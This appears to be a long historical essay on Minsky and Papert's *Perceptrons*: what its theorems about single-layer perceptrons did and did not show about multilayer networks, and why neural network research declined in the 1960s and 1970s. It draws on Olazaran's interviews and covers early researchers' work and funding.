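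In *Quote Origin*, O'Toole (2026) announced an article about this passage. He quoted only the words about the sterile extension and called them "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". The judgment turned out to be wrong, but in the full sentence Minsky and Papert present it as a conjecture and ask other researchers to test it.

The meaning of "sterile" here is not entirely clear. The surrounding sentences are about linearity and theorems, which suggests that Minsky and Papert expected multilayer machines to be unrewarding to study, a milder claim than that the machines would be useless. But their remarks on Gamba perceptrons two years later show that they also had doubts about what such machines could do.

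### Why the learning theorem does not carry over

Minsky and Papert had good mathematical reasons to expect trouble with learning in networks with more layers. If two settings of a single-layer perceptron's weights both classify every picture correctly, the setting halfway between them does too, because each of its sums is the average of two sums on the right side of the threshold. The convergence proof depends on the same regularity, since every correction moves the weights in the direction of all the correct settings at once.

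This regularity disappears when a network has hidden units. One network that computes XOR has two hidden units, each with a threshold of 0.5. The first has weights 1 and −1, so it turns on when only the first input is on. The second has weights −1 and 1, so it turns on when only the second input is on. The output unit turns on if either hidden unit does. Swapping the two hidden units' weights gives another correct network. But averaging the weights of these two networks makes all the weights into the hidden units 0, so both hidden units stay off and the output is always no.

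A second difficulty is that Rosenblatt's rule compares a unit's answer with the right one. The training examples give the right answer only for the output unit, not for the hidden units.

### Gamba perceptrons

The Italian researcher Augusto Gamba designed a pattern recogniser called PAPA in the early 1960s. Light from an image passed through a set of random masks (physical screens). A detector behind each mask switched on if enough light came through, and a perceptron unit added up the detectors' signals.

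Minsky and Papert made this design one of their families of perceptrons. Each feature in a Gamba perceptron may depend on every point of the picture, but it has to be a threshold unit connected directly to the points. This makes each feature a perceptron of order 1, which can't compute every function of the points. The machine counts as a single-layer perceptron if its features are fixed, as in PAPA, and as a multilayer network if they are learned.

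Minsky and Papert returned to these machines in a 1971 progress report for Project MAC, MIT's large computing research programme. *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1972), a reissue of their part of that report, describes the Gamba perceptron as a linear threshold function of many linear threshold functions. In the 1971 report, they wrote that "virtually nothing is known" about the machine's powers, but that they believed it could do "little more than can a low order perceptron". Harvey Cohen, who worked at their laboratory from 1974, later drew attention to these remarks.

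Taken literally, the belief was wrong, and properties from their own book refute it. A Gamba perceptron can compute parity with one hidden unit per point. The first unit switches on if at least one point is active, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output unit gives them alternating weights of 1 and −1, starting with 1. With three active points the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and with four it is 0. For 20 points this takes only 20 hidden units, and it avoids the enormous weights that masks need. The parity theorem still holds, because every hidden unit depends on all 20 points.

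A network with a hidden layer can also handle the row figures from the proof about connectedness. One hidden unit for each gap can detect whether any square in that gap is filled, and the output unit can require all the hidden units to be on. Two hidden units are enough for the regions in the And/Or theorem. A low-order perceptron cannot handle either case once the pictures are large.

Minsky and Papert may have been thinking of connectedness in pictures that are not limited to rows, where no such shortcut is obvious. A person also has to choose the weights in all these examples, so the examples do not show that a machine could have learned them. But the belief was about what the machines could do, and anyone could have checked that in 1971 with a few lines of arithmetic.

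### What people already knew

By 1969, researchers already knew that layered networks of threshold units can compute any Boolean function, which is any yes-or-no function of yes-or-no inputs. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts had shown this in 1943. One way to build such a network is to give it a hidden unit for every picture that should get the answer yes. Each hidden unit has weight 1 from every point that is active in its picture and −1 from every other point. Its threshold is the number of active points in that picture, so only that exact picture switches it on. The output unit answers yes if any hidden unit is on.

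Rosenblatt's existence theorem relied on much the same idea, with an association unit for every possible picture. The network just described is also a Gamba perceptron, so Gamba perceptrons can compute anything if they have enough hidden units. For parity on 20 points, this construction uses 524,288 hidden units, one for each picture with an odd number of active points, but 20 well-chosen units are enough. So the fact that these networks can compute anything doesn't show how large a network a given problem needs.

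Minsky knew all this well. His textbook *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967) uses McCulloch and Pitts's units to build simple computers. In section 13.2 of *Perceptrons*, he and Papert noted that "a universal computer could be built entirely out of linear threshold modules". They called the fact trivial and added that it did not reduce the theory of computation to the theory of perceptrons.

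This was a fair warning to enthusiasts, since a theory of the parts does not explain what someone can build from them. But for the same reason, the limits of a single perceptron are not limits on an assembly of threshold units.

### Four steps from the theorems to the verdict

The theorems are about perceptrons of bounded order. To conclude from them that neural networks were a dead end, one has to extend the results to all single-layer perceptrons, and then to what multilayer networks can represent. One then has to argue from what networks can represent to what they can be trained to do, and from what people could train in 1969 to the prospects of the whole approach.

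The theorems about perceptrons of bounded order depend on limits to the features, so they do not hold for all single-layer perceptrons. Minsky and Papert extended the conclusion to them all only as a claim about practice. They conceded that a perceptron's repertoire could "in principle" contain every property, but pointed out that this would require an astronomically large set of features, so any machine that someone could actually build has a limited repertoire.

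Rosenblatt had already proved that a machine with fewer association units than pictures cannot produce every classification. Minsky and Papert wanted to know whether particular properties were among those it cannot compute, which his proof does not show. For large features chosen at random, they had to rely on judgment, and they reasonably judged that a modest collection would miss the useful features. Readers who concluded that perceptrons cannot compute XOR or parity ignored the restriction on features.

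McCulloch and Pitts's result shows that the limits of single-layer perceptrons can't be extended to multilayer networks unless something restricts the network's size or wiring. The only limit in section 13.2 that follows from a proof applies to networks with a fixed number of layers and few connections per unit. Minsky and Papert never claimed that their theorems applied to multilayer networks in general. They expected so little of Gamba machines that they came close to believing multilayer networks had similar limits, but this was a judgment, and they made it while admitting that almost nothing was known.

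Minsky still held this view late in life, when he complained in an interview of a "false rumor" that a slightly different way of training had overcome the limits. He blamed the rumor for the lack of progress in understanding networks with many layers and no loops.

Rosenblatt used the word "perceptron" for a whole family of networks, including machines with more layers, but in the book it means a device in which only the final weights and the threshold can change. Anyone who read the theorems with Rosenblatt's meaning in mind could easily think they applied to the whole family, without noticing the difference.

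If a network cannot represent a property, it cannot be trained to compute it. Multilayer networks can represent the properties in question, but the theorems don't establish whether training them would succeed. The book's results on learning don't settle this either because, as Liu points out, training there means adjusting only the output unit while the hidden units stay fixed.

Minsky and Papert were pessimistic about multilayer machines because nobody had found a learning theorem for them and the virtues of the simple perceptron seemed unlikely to carry over. They drew this conclusion themselves and openly called it an intuition. The lack of a theorem is some evidence for it, but much weaker than a proof that no good method exists, and a method can work in practice without any guarantee, as backpropagation later did. Others were still working on the question. In the 1960s Rosenblatt's group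 at Cornell simulated perceptrons with additional layers, including a five-layer machine for analysing speech sounds.

In the introduction, Minsky and Papert called the perceptron, the kind of network their theorems cover, "one particularly simple version" of a broader idea. The broader idea was a network of simple, randomly connected elements that learns as a trainer strengthens or weakens the connections. They denied being against machines that learn. They wrote that adjusting weights could work well if someone had matched the features to the task, and gave Arthur Samuel's checkers program as an example.

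Minsky and Papert opposed giving a hard problem to an almost universal network whose features nobody had designed for it. In their view, "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure". This judgment about the approach applies well beyond perceptrons, and by 1971 it also guided their choice of research. In the progress report, on work partly funded by the Defense Department's research agency, they start from the view that thinking rests on symbolic descriptions and on processes that manipulate them. They did doubt the prospects of largely unstructured networks, but their reasons came from a theory of intelligence that none of the theorems establish. Readers who cited the theorems as the reason made the doubt seem more certain than it was.

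Minsky and Papert also appealed to experience, estimating that perhaps as many as a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons and similar machines. They called the results "generally disappointing". By their account, the machines usually did quite well on very simple problems but deteriorated rapidly on harder ones, and making them larger or running them for longer seldom helped much. If this is accurate, it is more direct evidence against the approach than any theorem about order, because it comes from attempts to train networks. But the introduction gives no figures for these experiments, and Minsky and Papert chose not to name most of the work they criticised, so readers of the book had no way to check.

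## Had neural network research stalled before 1969?

Two of the three main American groups working on neural networks, Bernard Widrow's at Stanford University and Charles Rosen's at the nearby Stanford Research Institute (SRI), had given them up three years before *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969, so the book cannot be why they stopped. Only Rosenblatt's group at Cornell was still at work when it came out. Minsky's own influence is harder to rule out, because he had been attacking the approach at conferences since the late 1950s. Much of what we know about the three groups comes from Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved about twenty years later.

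### The layer nobody could train

All three groups were limited by the lack of a dependable way to find the weights in a network with more than one learned layer. J. K. Hawkins had noted in a 1961 review that nobody had found a general rule for teaching the intermediate layers. A year later Rosenblatt included an efficient training scheme for the lower layers in a list of fifteen open problems.

Widrow came closest to a partial solution. His basic unit, the adaline, was a threshold unit with adjustable weights. In 1959 he and his student Marcian Hoff devised a training rule for it called least mean squares (LMS). Unlike Rosenblatt's rule, LMS compares the weighted sum *s*, before the threshold, with a target value *t*, and changes each weight by η(*t* − *s*)*x*ᵢ. If *s* is 0.4, *t* is 1 and the step size η is 0.1, the weight of every active input goes up by 0.06, even if the unit's answer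 was already right.

Widrow then combined several adalines into a machine called the madaline, which combines their answers into one by a fixed rule such as a majority vote. Suppose three adalines have sums of 0.8, −0.1 and −0.9, and each votes yes if its sum is above 0. The result is no, by two votes to one. If the right answer is yes, one of the no votes has to change. The trainer adjusts only the adaline with the sum of −0.1, because it needs a smaller increase than the other to rise above 0.

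A madaline can compute XOR. One adaline outputs yes if at least one input is on, another outputs yes unless both are on, and a third always outputs no. The madaline outputs the majority, which is yes only when exactly one input is on. Training sets the weights of these adalines, which are the hidden units.

The method works because each vote has a fixed, known weight. If the weights can change too, the trainer has to decide after every error whether to change a vote or its weight, and a later correction may undo the benefit. In 1962 Widrow described a procedure for this case. It looked for the smallest set of changes in the first layer that would correct the output, and adjusted the second layer only if no such set existed. He reported good results with a network of three adalines feeding a fourth, and was testing larger ones. He later told Olazaran that his group had "tried, and tried, and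 tried, but never succeeded" in finding a general rule.

### Widrow's group finds a better use for its rule

Widrow said that this failure was the main reason he stopped working on neural networks. He also had another field to move into, because LMS turned out to be very good at processing signals. An adaline without its threshold is an adaptive filter, a device that forms a weighted sum of recent samples of a signal and keeps adjusting the weights.

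Engineers used such filters to remove echoes from long-distance telephone lines. The filter takes in the caller's outgoing voice, estimates its echo, and subtracts the estimate from the returning signal. Any remaining echo is the error that LMS adjusts the weights to reduce. A single layer is enough because an echo is close to a weighted sum of earlier sounds. Widrow's group built antennas that learned to suppress a jamming signal, and researchers at Bell Laboratories used adaptive filters to correct distortion in high-speed modems.

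Widrow dated his group's change of direction to about 1965 or 1966, when he remembered Hoff leaving for the chip maker Intel. His memory cannot be quite right, because Intel was founded in 1968. But the group published its work on adaptive antennas in 1967, so the change did come before *Perceptrons*. When Widrow read the book, he thought its proofs were irrelevant to the more complicated networks his group had studied. The XOR example supports his view, although the group had abandoned the most ambitious of those networks because it could not train them.

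### SRI goes from MINOS to a robot

The SRI group built a machine called MINOS under two Army contracts that ran from April 1960 to January 1966. In its first version, 100 lenses made copies of a picture, and each copy passed through a mask that tested for some feature. The 100 yes-or-no signals went to 66 threshold units, which had 6,600 adjustable weights in total. Each of the six outputs was a majority vote among eleven of those units, much as in a madaline. The designers had rejected Rosenblatt's random connections after reading about experiments on cats and frogs, which showed that the early stages of vision pick out particular features.

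The results were modest. In one test, the group trained MINOS on 75 slides of military map symbols in 15 categories. After 75 passes through the slides, it still made about five errors per pass, and the test ended when the projector broke down. Because MINOS had been trained on these slides, the test did not show how well it would do with new ones. Olazaran found the published reports too incomplete for a proper assessment. In its own conclusions, the group stressed the difficulty of handling overlapping figures.

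Nils Nilsson, the group's main theorist, wrote in 1965 that no efficient rule existed for training all the layers of such a machine. He later told Olazaran that he had worked on the problem for a while without much progress. Rosen called it the "most critical" problem and said everybody knew about it. By about 1966, Nilsson thought the group had gone nearly as far as it could, and the Army money was running out.

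Symbolic AI was also becoming more attractive. At MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Larry Roberts had written a program that turned photographs of blocks into line drawings and matched them with stored geometric models. The program impressed the SRI researchers who were most interested in vision. SRI's group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. They then designed Shakey, a mobile robot that planned routes around a room of large blocks and could push a block from one room to another.

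According to Rosen, persuading the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to fund Shakey took a year and a half to two years, partly because some of the people he had to convince disliked perceptrons. So the group's reputation for neural networks was already a handicap with the biggest funder of AI. Peter Hart, who joined SRI in 1966, recalled that the group already thought about the problem in terms of programs and representations, and that the neural network approach was no longer intellectually respected.

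### Rosenblatt carries on

Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons until his death. His last big project was Tobermory, a machine he wanted to see, hear and speak, named after a talking cat in a story by Saki. A colleague, Richard O'Brien, remembered its equipment filling a large room at Cornell, and said the machine was supposed to notice a mouse running past and identify it aloud.

By then perceptrons were only one of Rosenblatt's interests. He injected rats with brain extracts from trained rats to see whether learning could pass from one animal to another, and he worked on a method for detecting planets around other stars. Dobson and Mosteirin (2025) argue in *perceptron*, a book that combines poems with a biography of Rosenblatt, that an interest in how learning is acquired and transferred connected much of this work. They also write that by 1971 his peers regarded almost all of it as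 a failure and the public had largely forgotten him. He died in a sailing accident on Chesapeake Bay on 11 July 1971, his forty-third birthday.

Olazaran found little evidence of how Rosenblatt reacted to the book. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in a 1970 review, citing recent studies of multilayer perceptrons and of networks with feedback. Block admitted that work on machines with additional layers had been difficult, but thought their abilities were "still mostly unexplored". Some research was therefore going on when the book came out, although the Cornell group could no longer recruit others as it had once recruited SRI.

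### Where the money went

Neural networks and symbolic AI had never received equal funding. Olazaran quotes a 1988 history for the common story that the book caused almost all the funding to move from neural networks to symbolic AI, but ARPA had begun supporting a few centres of symbolic AI, chiefly MIT, Carnegie and Stanford, in the early 1960s. The sociologist James Fleck estimated that ARPA supplied about 75% of American AI funding for the ten years from 1964.

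Rosenblatt depended on the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which had supported his programme since July 1957, according to kube-dojo's online history *The Perceptron*. Marvin Denicoff, who managed AI projects at ONR, said that in the 1960s the office could spend $40,000 or $50,000 where ARPA could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA's combined budget for computing and behavioural sciences was about $11 million in 1962, according to kube-dojo's *The Cold War Blank Check*.

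The difference mattered because research on this scale needed computers. The ARPA centres had good access to large digital machines, but SRI did not get one for its neural network work until June 1964, when the project was nearly over. Widrow, Rosen and Rosenblatt had all put much of their effort into building special hardware with adjustable electrical parts. By about 1965 digital computers were improving so fast that most customers no longer wanted analogue ones, which also put the neural network machines at a disadvantage.

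Rosenblatt wanted money for a much larger machine and could not get it. Denicoff was certain this had happened "well before" the book. He thought Rosenblatt was doing traditional science and could not promise a large practical return. Marshall Yovits, who had been responsible for the perceptron grant at ONR, said a large machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. Rosenblatt also had no security clearance. Yovits attributed this to his involvement in a peace movement during the Korean War, but said ONR had managed to work with him anyway.

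At a memorial event in July 1971, O'Brien gave a different account. He said that only a few years earlier Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in grants, and that the Mansfield Amendment, which required military research money to go to work of direct military relevance, had made the money melt "like summer snow". O'Brien's figure is hard to reconcile with Denicoff's unless it included grants for Rosenblatt's other research. The amendment became law on 19 November 1969, the year the book appeared, so a fall in Rosenblatt's funding after that date is weak evidence that the book caused it. Pressure for practical results had been growing since about 1965, and it also hurt symbolic AI, where ARPA later cut the funding for Shakey.

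Denicoff had a more general theory that any field makes 80% or 90% of its progress within a few years of first getting money, and then slows down. He had often heard researchers insist that one more year, or one more million dollars, would have been enough. His figure is only an impression, and the later success of neural networks shows how badly it can mislead. But his theory describes how a funder could lose interest in perceptrons without having read a proof about them.

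### What Minsky and Papert did before the book

Minsky and Papert were campaigning against neural network research long before 1969, and they were open about their concern with its funding. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers were trying to get funds for bigger machines although they "didn't seem to be going anywhere", and that this was when he and Papert began working out what the machines could do. Papert wrote in 1988 that they were driven partly by seeing money and effort wasted on misleading attempts at practical applications.

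Anyone who followed the subject could have known Minsky and Papert's argument two or three years before the book was published. From about 1965 they gave talks and circulated preprints. In 1966 they presented results at a mathematics symposium and at a meeting on bionics, the field that tries to copy biological systems in machines. They also argued their case at a workshop in Puerto Rico, though accounts differ on the date. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, which contained many of the book's main theorems, came out in 1967.

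Richard Duda, of the SRI group, remembered Minsky visiting a couple of times as a consultant and said Minsky was familiar with MINOS. Rosen said Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Yovits complained that people at MIT disparaged everything Rosenblatt did and much of what ONR did to support him.

These recollections show that the criticism reached both researchers and funders, but not how much it changed their decisions. Olazaran thinks Minsky probably had a strong influence on SRI's change of direction, which is plausible, especially given Rosen's trouble with ARPA. But the SRI researchers who explained the change to Olazaran spoke mainly of a training problem they could not solve, money that was running out and more interesting work elsewhere. Widrow's case is clearer, because he left for signal processing and did not depend on symbolic AI.

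### Research outside American AI

Neural network research continued in Kyiv, where Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa published a method in 1965 for training networks with many layers. Each unit takes two inputs, *x* and *y*, and computes a quadratic function of them, *a* + *bx* + *cy* + *dx*² + *exy* + *fy*². Ordinary regression chooses the six coefficients so that the unit predicts the final answer as well as it can. The method keeps the units that do best on a separate set of examples and feeds their outputs to the next layer. It stops adding layers when another one no longer improves the predictions. In 1971 Ivakhnenko described a network with eight layers.

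This avoids the problem Widrow could not solve, because each unit learns directly from the right answer and never has to be adjusted to suit the layers above it. XOR takes a single unit, since *x* + *y* − 2*xy* is correct for all four inputs. The method did train multilayer networks, but it was not a general solution. It can fail on the parity of three points, even though two layers of these units can represent it. When all eight pictures are equally common, no pair of points gives any information about the answer, so regression finds nothing useful for the first layer to compute.

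In Japan, Shun'ichi Amari proposed in 1967 that networks with hidden units could learn by repeatedly changing their weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. Kunihiko Fukushima later built the neocognitron, which he described in 1980. It alternated layers that detected features with layers that tolerated small shifts in position, so it could recognise a character that had moved, which Rosenblatt's simple perceptron could not do without retraining. In his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard, Paul Werbos worked out the calculation behind backpropagation, the method that later made multilayer networks practical.

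Other researchers moved closer to the study of the brain. Christoph von der Malsburg and David Willshaw modelled how nerve connections arrange themselves into maps, in which neighbouring points in one sheet of cells connect to neighbouring points in another. Their work inspired Teuvo Kohonen, in Finland, to develop a learning algorithm for similar maps in the early 1980s. Kohonen, Willshaw and the American James Anderson also studied associative memories, which recall a whole pattern from part of it. Stephen Grossberg, who taught at MIT from 1967 to 1975, developed networks that learn without being told the right answers.

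In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council and treated computer models of the nervous system as one of the field's three main areas. He thought the models would succeed only if they stayed close to psychology and neurobiology.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber rightly rejects the idea that research on deep networks came to a general halt, citing the work of Ivakhnenko and Lapa, among others. But their work does not show that an American trying to build intelligent machines out of neural networks in 1972 could easily find money or colleagues. Olazaran describes the researchers of the 1970s as scattered individuals, far from the main centres of AI, and says the field was less active then than at any other time in its history.

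### How much did the book change?

Robert Hecht-Nielsen, who helped bring neural networks into industry in the 1980s, blamed Minsky and Papert for destroying the field. In his textbook *Neurocomputing* (1990), he described a campaign to discredit neural networks and divert their funding to AI through personal persuasion, an unpublished manuscript, and *Perceptrons* itself. Widrow and Michael Arbib, who had both worked on neural networks in the 1960s, thought that most researchers had left the field before *Perceptrons* appeared.

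Minsky gave conflicting accounts of whether the book ended perceptron research. In 1981 he told the journalist Jeremy Bernstein that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before 1969 and that "our book put a stop to those". He later told Olazaran that by the mid-1960s, when SRI changed direction, "the perceptron project was really dead". His estimates of the field's size also varied. The book mentions perhaps a hundred groups, but he told Olazaran of maybe thousands of projects. None of these figures comes from a count of papers or grants, so they cannot show whether activity fell faster after 1969 than before.

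The dates are better evidence, and they fit Widrow and Arbib's account. Widrow's group and SRI had both left neural network research by about 1966, and Rosenblatt had already failed to get the money he wanted. All of this would have happened even if Minsky and Papert had never published the book. Hecht-Nielsen's claim about the earlier campaign is more plausible, because that campaign began early enough to have had an effect. It probably made funders more sceptical and made it easier for SRI to move to symbolic AI. But all three groups would still have been stuck on the same training problem without any critics.

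Olazaran himself gives the critics more weight. He calls the book the "last push" in a crisis that was well under way, and says the researchers he interviewed confirmed that Minsky and Papert's arguments had already affected the field by the mid-1960s. His theory of science also inclines him to this view, since he holds that evidence alone never ends a scientific controversy and that one side wins by gathering more allies and resources. The theory explains well why so few people defended Rosenblatt in 1969, but it is less convincing about Widrow, who wanted his networks to work and says he gave up because they did not.

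The book could still have kept new people out. Grossberg wrote in 1989 that everyone who managed to work on neural networks in the 1960s and 1970s could attest to the "dampening effects" of Minsky and Papert's hostility. He was at MIT for much of that time and saw it himself, but he was describing the two men's conduct over many years as well as their book. Many researchers in Europe and Japan carried on, although they could read the same theorems. They did not depend on ARPA, and most were trying to understand the brain, so they were not competing with symbolic AI for the same grants. That suggests the proofs did most harm where one agency paid for most of the research and had already chosen symbolic AI.

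## How did the book come to be read as a verdict on all neural networks?

The first reviewers of *Perceptrons* mostly treated it as the start of a subject. Allen Newell, a leader of symbolic AI, opened his 1969 review in *Science* with "This is a great book". Michael Arbib wrote that year that readers had hailed it as "an exciting new chapter in the theory of pattern recognition". Yet during the 1970s most people in AI came to believe that Minsky and Papert had shown neural networks to be a dead end, although nobody had proved a new theorem to justify this. Historians disagree about why this belief spread.

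### What the reviewers made of it

The mathematician Jan Mycielski reviewed the book for the American Mathematical Society in 1972. He wrote that people had placed great hopes in the perceptron's learning rule as a way to recognise patterns, and that the theorems showed it was not a universal method. But he did not share Minsky and Papert's distrust of general methods. He pointed out that nobody had found anything like the laws of thermodynamics that would rule out a large but simply described machine as intelligent as an animal or a human being. His review shows that a reader could accept the theorems without accepting the wider verdict.

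Mycielski recommended the book for seminars because it contained so many open problems, but in 1981 Minsky told Bernstein that it had been "too good", because he and Papert had settled all the easy conjectures and left nothing for students to do. That might explain why few people went on proving theorems about single-layer perceptrons, but it can't explain why so few tested the conjecture about machines with more layers, which he and Papert had explicitly left open.

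Rosenblatt's colleague David Block wrote the most hostile review, in 1970. According to *Minsky & Papert's "Perceptrons"* (2017), a seminar note that reprints parts of it, Block praised the book's "mathematical virtuosity" but called its title "seriously misleading to the naive reader". He complained that Minsky and Papert had taken a small subclass of Rosenblatt's machines and given it the name of the whole class. He compared them to a mohel, the man who performs a Jewish circumcision, throwing the baby into the furnace, then handing the father the foreskin and saying it will never amount to much.

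Block also explained that Rosenblatt's group valued the convergence theorem because it showed that even the simplest adaptive network could improve, which made richer networks worth trying. They did not think the simple perceptron was a reasonable model of the brain, and Block admitted that no existing perceptron could "even begin to compete with a mouse". In his view, Minsky and Papert had mistaken the group's "temporary handhold" for "the final structure".

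This is a good answer to anyone who applies the theorems to all of Rosenblatt's machines. It is a weaker defence of his programme, because a first step is useful only if another can follow. Rosenblatt had been working on perceptrons for thirteen years by then, and Block could say only that machines with an extra layer might prove to have rich behaviour once somebody had the mathematics to analyse them.

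Widrow later made much the same complaint to Olazaran, saying that Minsky and Papert had defined the perceptron "sufficiently narrowly so that they could prove that it couldn't do anything". That is unfair, since they also proved that perceptrons with small features can recognise convex figures and much else. When the book came out, Widrow had moved on to signal processing and did not consider answering it.

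### Is it a fault to fail at parity?

Block's other argument was about the perceptron's purpose. Minsky and Papert had shown that a short program for an ordinary computer can work out parity and connectedness, which made the perceptron's difficulties with them look like a serious fault. The philosopher Larry Laudan later proposed that a problem counts against a theory once a rival theory has solved it. Parity counts against perceptrons by that test, which Olazaran discusses and rejects.

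Block compared the perceptron with people instead. Nobody can see at a glance whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is even. The cover of *Perceptrons* shows two patterns, one connected and one not, and Block thought it virtually impossible to tell by eye which was which. Rosenblatt was trying to model human perception, so he would have been content with a machine that shared these weaknesses and, according to Block, would even have thought less of one that did not. The psychologist Earl Hunt similarly noted in his review that people in experiments also find the exclusive-or rule hard to learn.

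In 1990 Widrow and his colleague Michael Lehr went further and described the limited powers of a single threshold unit as a strength. A table that lists every picture with its right answer can represent parity perfectly, but a table of only the training examples gives no answer for a new picture. A device that can represent fewer functions is less able to memorise its examples in this way, so if it fits them, it is more likely to be right about new pictures.

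So people who accepted the same theorem could see it as a defeat for perceptrons, as irrelevant, or even as a point in perceptrons' favour. Sociologists of science call this interpretative flexibility. Olazaran notes that neural network researchers used it to their advantage. When a machine worked well, they did not worry whether the brain worked the same way, but when it did badly, they pointed out that people did badly too.

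Block was right about parity, but someone who traces the lines on the book's cover with a finger can find out which pattern is connected. A full model of human perception would need a step-by-step process like this, which the simple perceptron lacks. Rosenblatt had also listed separating a figure from its background among his machine's defects, and people usually do that without effort. The comparison with people also would not have reassured an army that wanted a machine to read its map symbols.

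### How the argument ended

If the theorems left room for disagreement, they can't fully explain why it ended. Olazaran attributes the official interpretation to the rise of symbolic AI as an established field with its own system for distributing money and authority.

Such a dispute reaches closure when people stop arguing and treat one interpretation as settled. Olazaran, following the sociologist Bruno Latour, argues that one side wins by connecting its claim to other things people rely on, such as published results, working machines and institutions, so that an opponent has to challenge all of them at once. Minsky and Papert could point to the digital computer and the programs of symbolic AI. Block cited studies in reply, but few laboratories backed them.

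Newell's 1983 history of AI suggests how a judgment on one machine could spread to a whole approach. Researchers in the early 1960s disagreed about whether to use continuous quantities or symbols, whether to study recognition or problem solving, whether to learn from the brain or from psychology, and whether to focus on learning or performance. They held these views in many combinations. Samuel's checkers program, for example, learned by adjusting weights but also searched ahead through possible moves.

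According to Newell, the four questions had merged into one by about 1965, with symbols, problem solving, psychology and performance on one side and neural networks on the other. Someone who heard that perceptrons had failed could then easily conclude that learning machines and brain-like machines in general had failed too. Newell could not name an event that marked the change, but Olazaran suggests it was the crisis in neural network research.

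The absence of a rival then became an argument for symbolic AI. In 1976 Newell and Simon set out the evidence for their hypothesis that intelligence, in both people and machines, depends on manipulating symbols. Part of that evidence was "the absence of specific competing hypotheses". But few people in American AI had the money or encouragement to develop one, partly because the field thought the question was settled.

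Olazaran took another idea from the sociologist Trevor Pinch, who had studied a disputed proof in quantum physics. Triple Ampersand's *Kernelled Connections* (2020) describes Pinch's distinction between two ways of treating a result. People who work on the question treat the result as still open to qualification (the research-area mode), while people who work on something else treat it as finished, with a meaning everyone knows (the official-history mode). Widrow knew which networks the theorems left out because he had built some of them. A researcher in symbolic AI had no need to check, and could repeat in good faith that Minsky and Papert had discredited perceptrons.

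Minsky compared *Perceptrons* to the *Necronomicon*, the volume of forbidden lore in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, which many people know about but few have read.

### Power or evidence?

Olazaran goes further, writing that there was "nothing intrinsically compelling" in Minsky and Papert's study of the perceptron's limitations. Block did not dispute the theorems, only how much they mattered for other machines, and Olazaran is right that none of them justified rejecting multilayer networks. But Olazaran then concludes that the link between the theorems and the rejection was social and not logical, which leaves out the possibility that repeated failure gave people evidence, though not proof, against such networks. By 1969 three capable groups had failed to find a dependable way to train hidden units.

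Olazaran does discuss this failure, using the term "reverse salient", which the historian of technology Thomas Hughes borrowed from military history. A reverse salient is a section of an advancing front that has fallen behind the rest. Hughes thought that inventors make progress when they turn such a weak point into a "critical problem", one they have defined well enough to start solving. In Olazaran's view, Minsky and Papert helped to "construct" multilayer training as a reverse salient by discussing almost nothing else about multilayer machines.

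Olazaran's argument here doesn't fit the dates. Hawkins, Rosenblatt and Nilsson had all described the same gap by 1965, and Olazaran himself reports that the field had long seen it as a problem to work on. Minsky and Papert made the problem better known to outsiders, but their critics and admirers would have faced it anyway.

The later history fits both explanations. Olazaran treats the revival of neural networks in the late 1980s as further evidence that the original arguments could be interpreted in more than one way. But the revival came with a practical method for training hidden units, as one would expect if the lack of such a method had been the main obstacle.

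The training failure explains why Widrow's group turned to other work, and why a sensible funder in 1969 might have refused to pay for a bigger perceptron. It supports the judgment that nobody could yet make these networks learn, though somebody might succeed later. It doesn't explain why people remembered that judgment as a proof, or why Block's objection had so little effect. Olazaran's account of closure explains both, because the researchers who dominated AI had no need for the qualification and few of their colleagues were in a position to insist on it.

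### Rival histories

A purely technical explanation also has to account for why only neural networks lost nearly all their support when symbolic AI had a scaling problem too. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, both critics of symbolic AI, emphasizes this problem. Symbolic programs searched through combinations of steps, and the number of combinations grows exponentially as problems get longer. With ten choices at each step, there are ten billion possible sequences of ten steps. Lighthill blamed this growth for AI's disappointing results only a few years after Minsky and Papert had complained that perceptrons deteriorated on harder problems.

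Dreyfus and Dreyfus attribute this partly to a philosophical prejudice. They argue that philosophers since Descartes have tended to assume that understanding something means breaking it down into simple elements and rules for combining them. Symbolic programs are built on that assumption. But a hidden unit in a neural network need not stand for anything a person would recognise, and the meaning may lie only in the pattern as a whole. Minsky and Papert called this kind of thinking "holistic", and wrote in their book that they felt a "therapeutic compulsion" to dispel it before it could haunt AI.

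The prejudice was real, at least in these two authors. But Dreyfus and Dreyfus concede that prejudice alone is too simple an explanation, and they add a more convincing one. Symbolic programs proved theorems and solved puzzles with apparently little effort, whereas a perceptron needed a great deal of calculation to tell horizontal lines from vertical ones. Many researchers assumed that thinking was separate from recognising patterns, and more important. On that assumption, symbolic AI looked far ahead, even though nobody had shown that either approach could handle the complexity of the real world.

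Their complaint about the mathematics is less persuasive. They object that Minsky and Papert ignored Rosenblatt's proof that a probabilistic training method, which passed errors back from the output to earlier layers, would converge. But a guarantee that training will eventually succeed can be useless in practice, as it is for parity with masks. Rosenblatt still listed an efficient way to train the lower layers as an open problem.

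Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, blamed the culture of AI for how the book was read. He mocked the popular history as a version of Snow White, in which a jealous sister science sends him and Minsky to kill neural networks so that she can keep the Defense Department's money. He said that he and Minsky had wanted to find out which tasks do and do not suit a perceptron, and that more than half of the book was about surprising things perceptrons can do.

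But AI researchers, he wrote, were looking for a single mechanism that would produce every kind of intelligence. He traced this "universalism" to the ambition of building a mind, to the mathematicians among the field's founders, and to sponsors who wanted their money to bring benefits beyond one product. People with this outlook want to know whether a mechanism is good or bad in general. He wrote that for a mechanism "being understood can be a fate as bad as death", because when somebody shows exactly what it can do, these people also learn what it cannot do and drop it.

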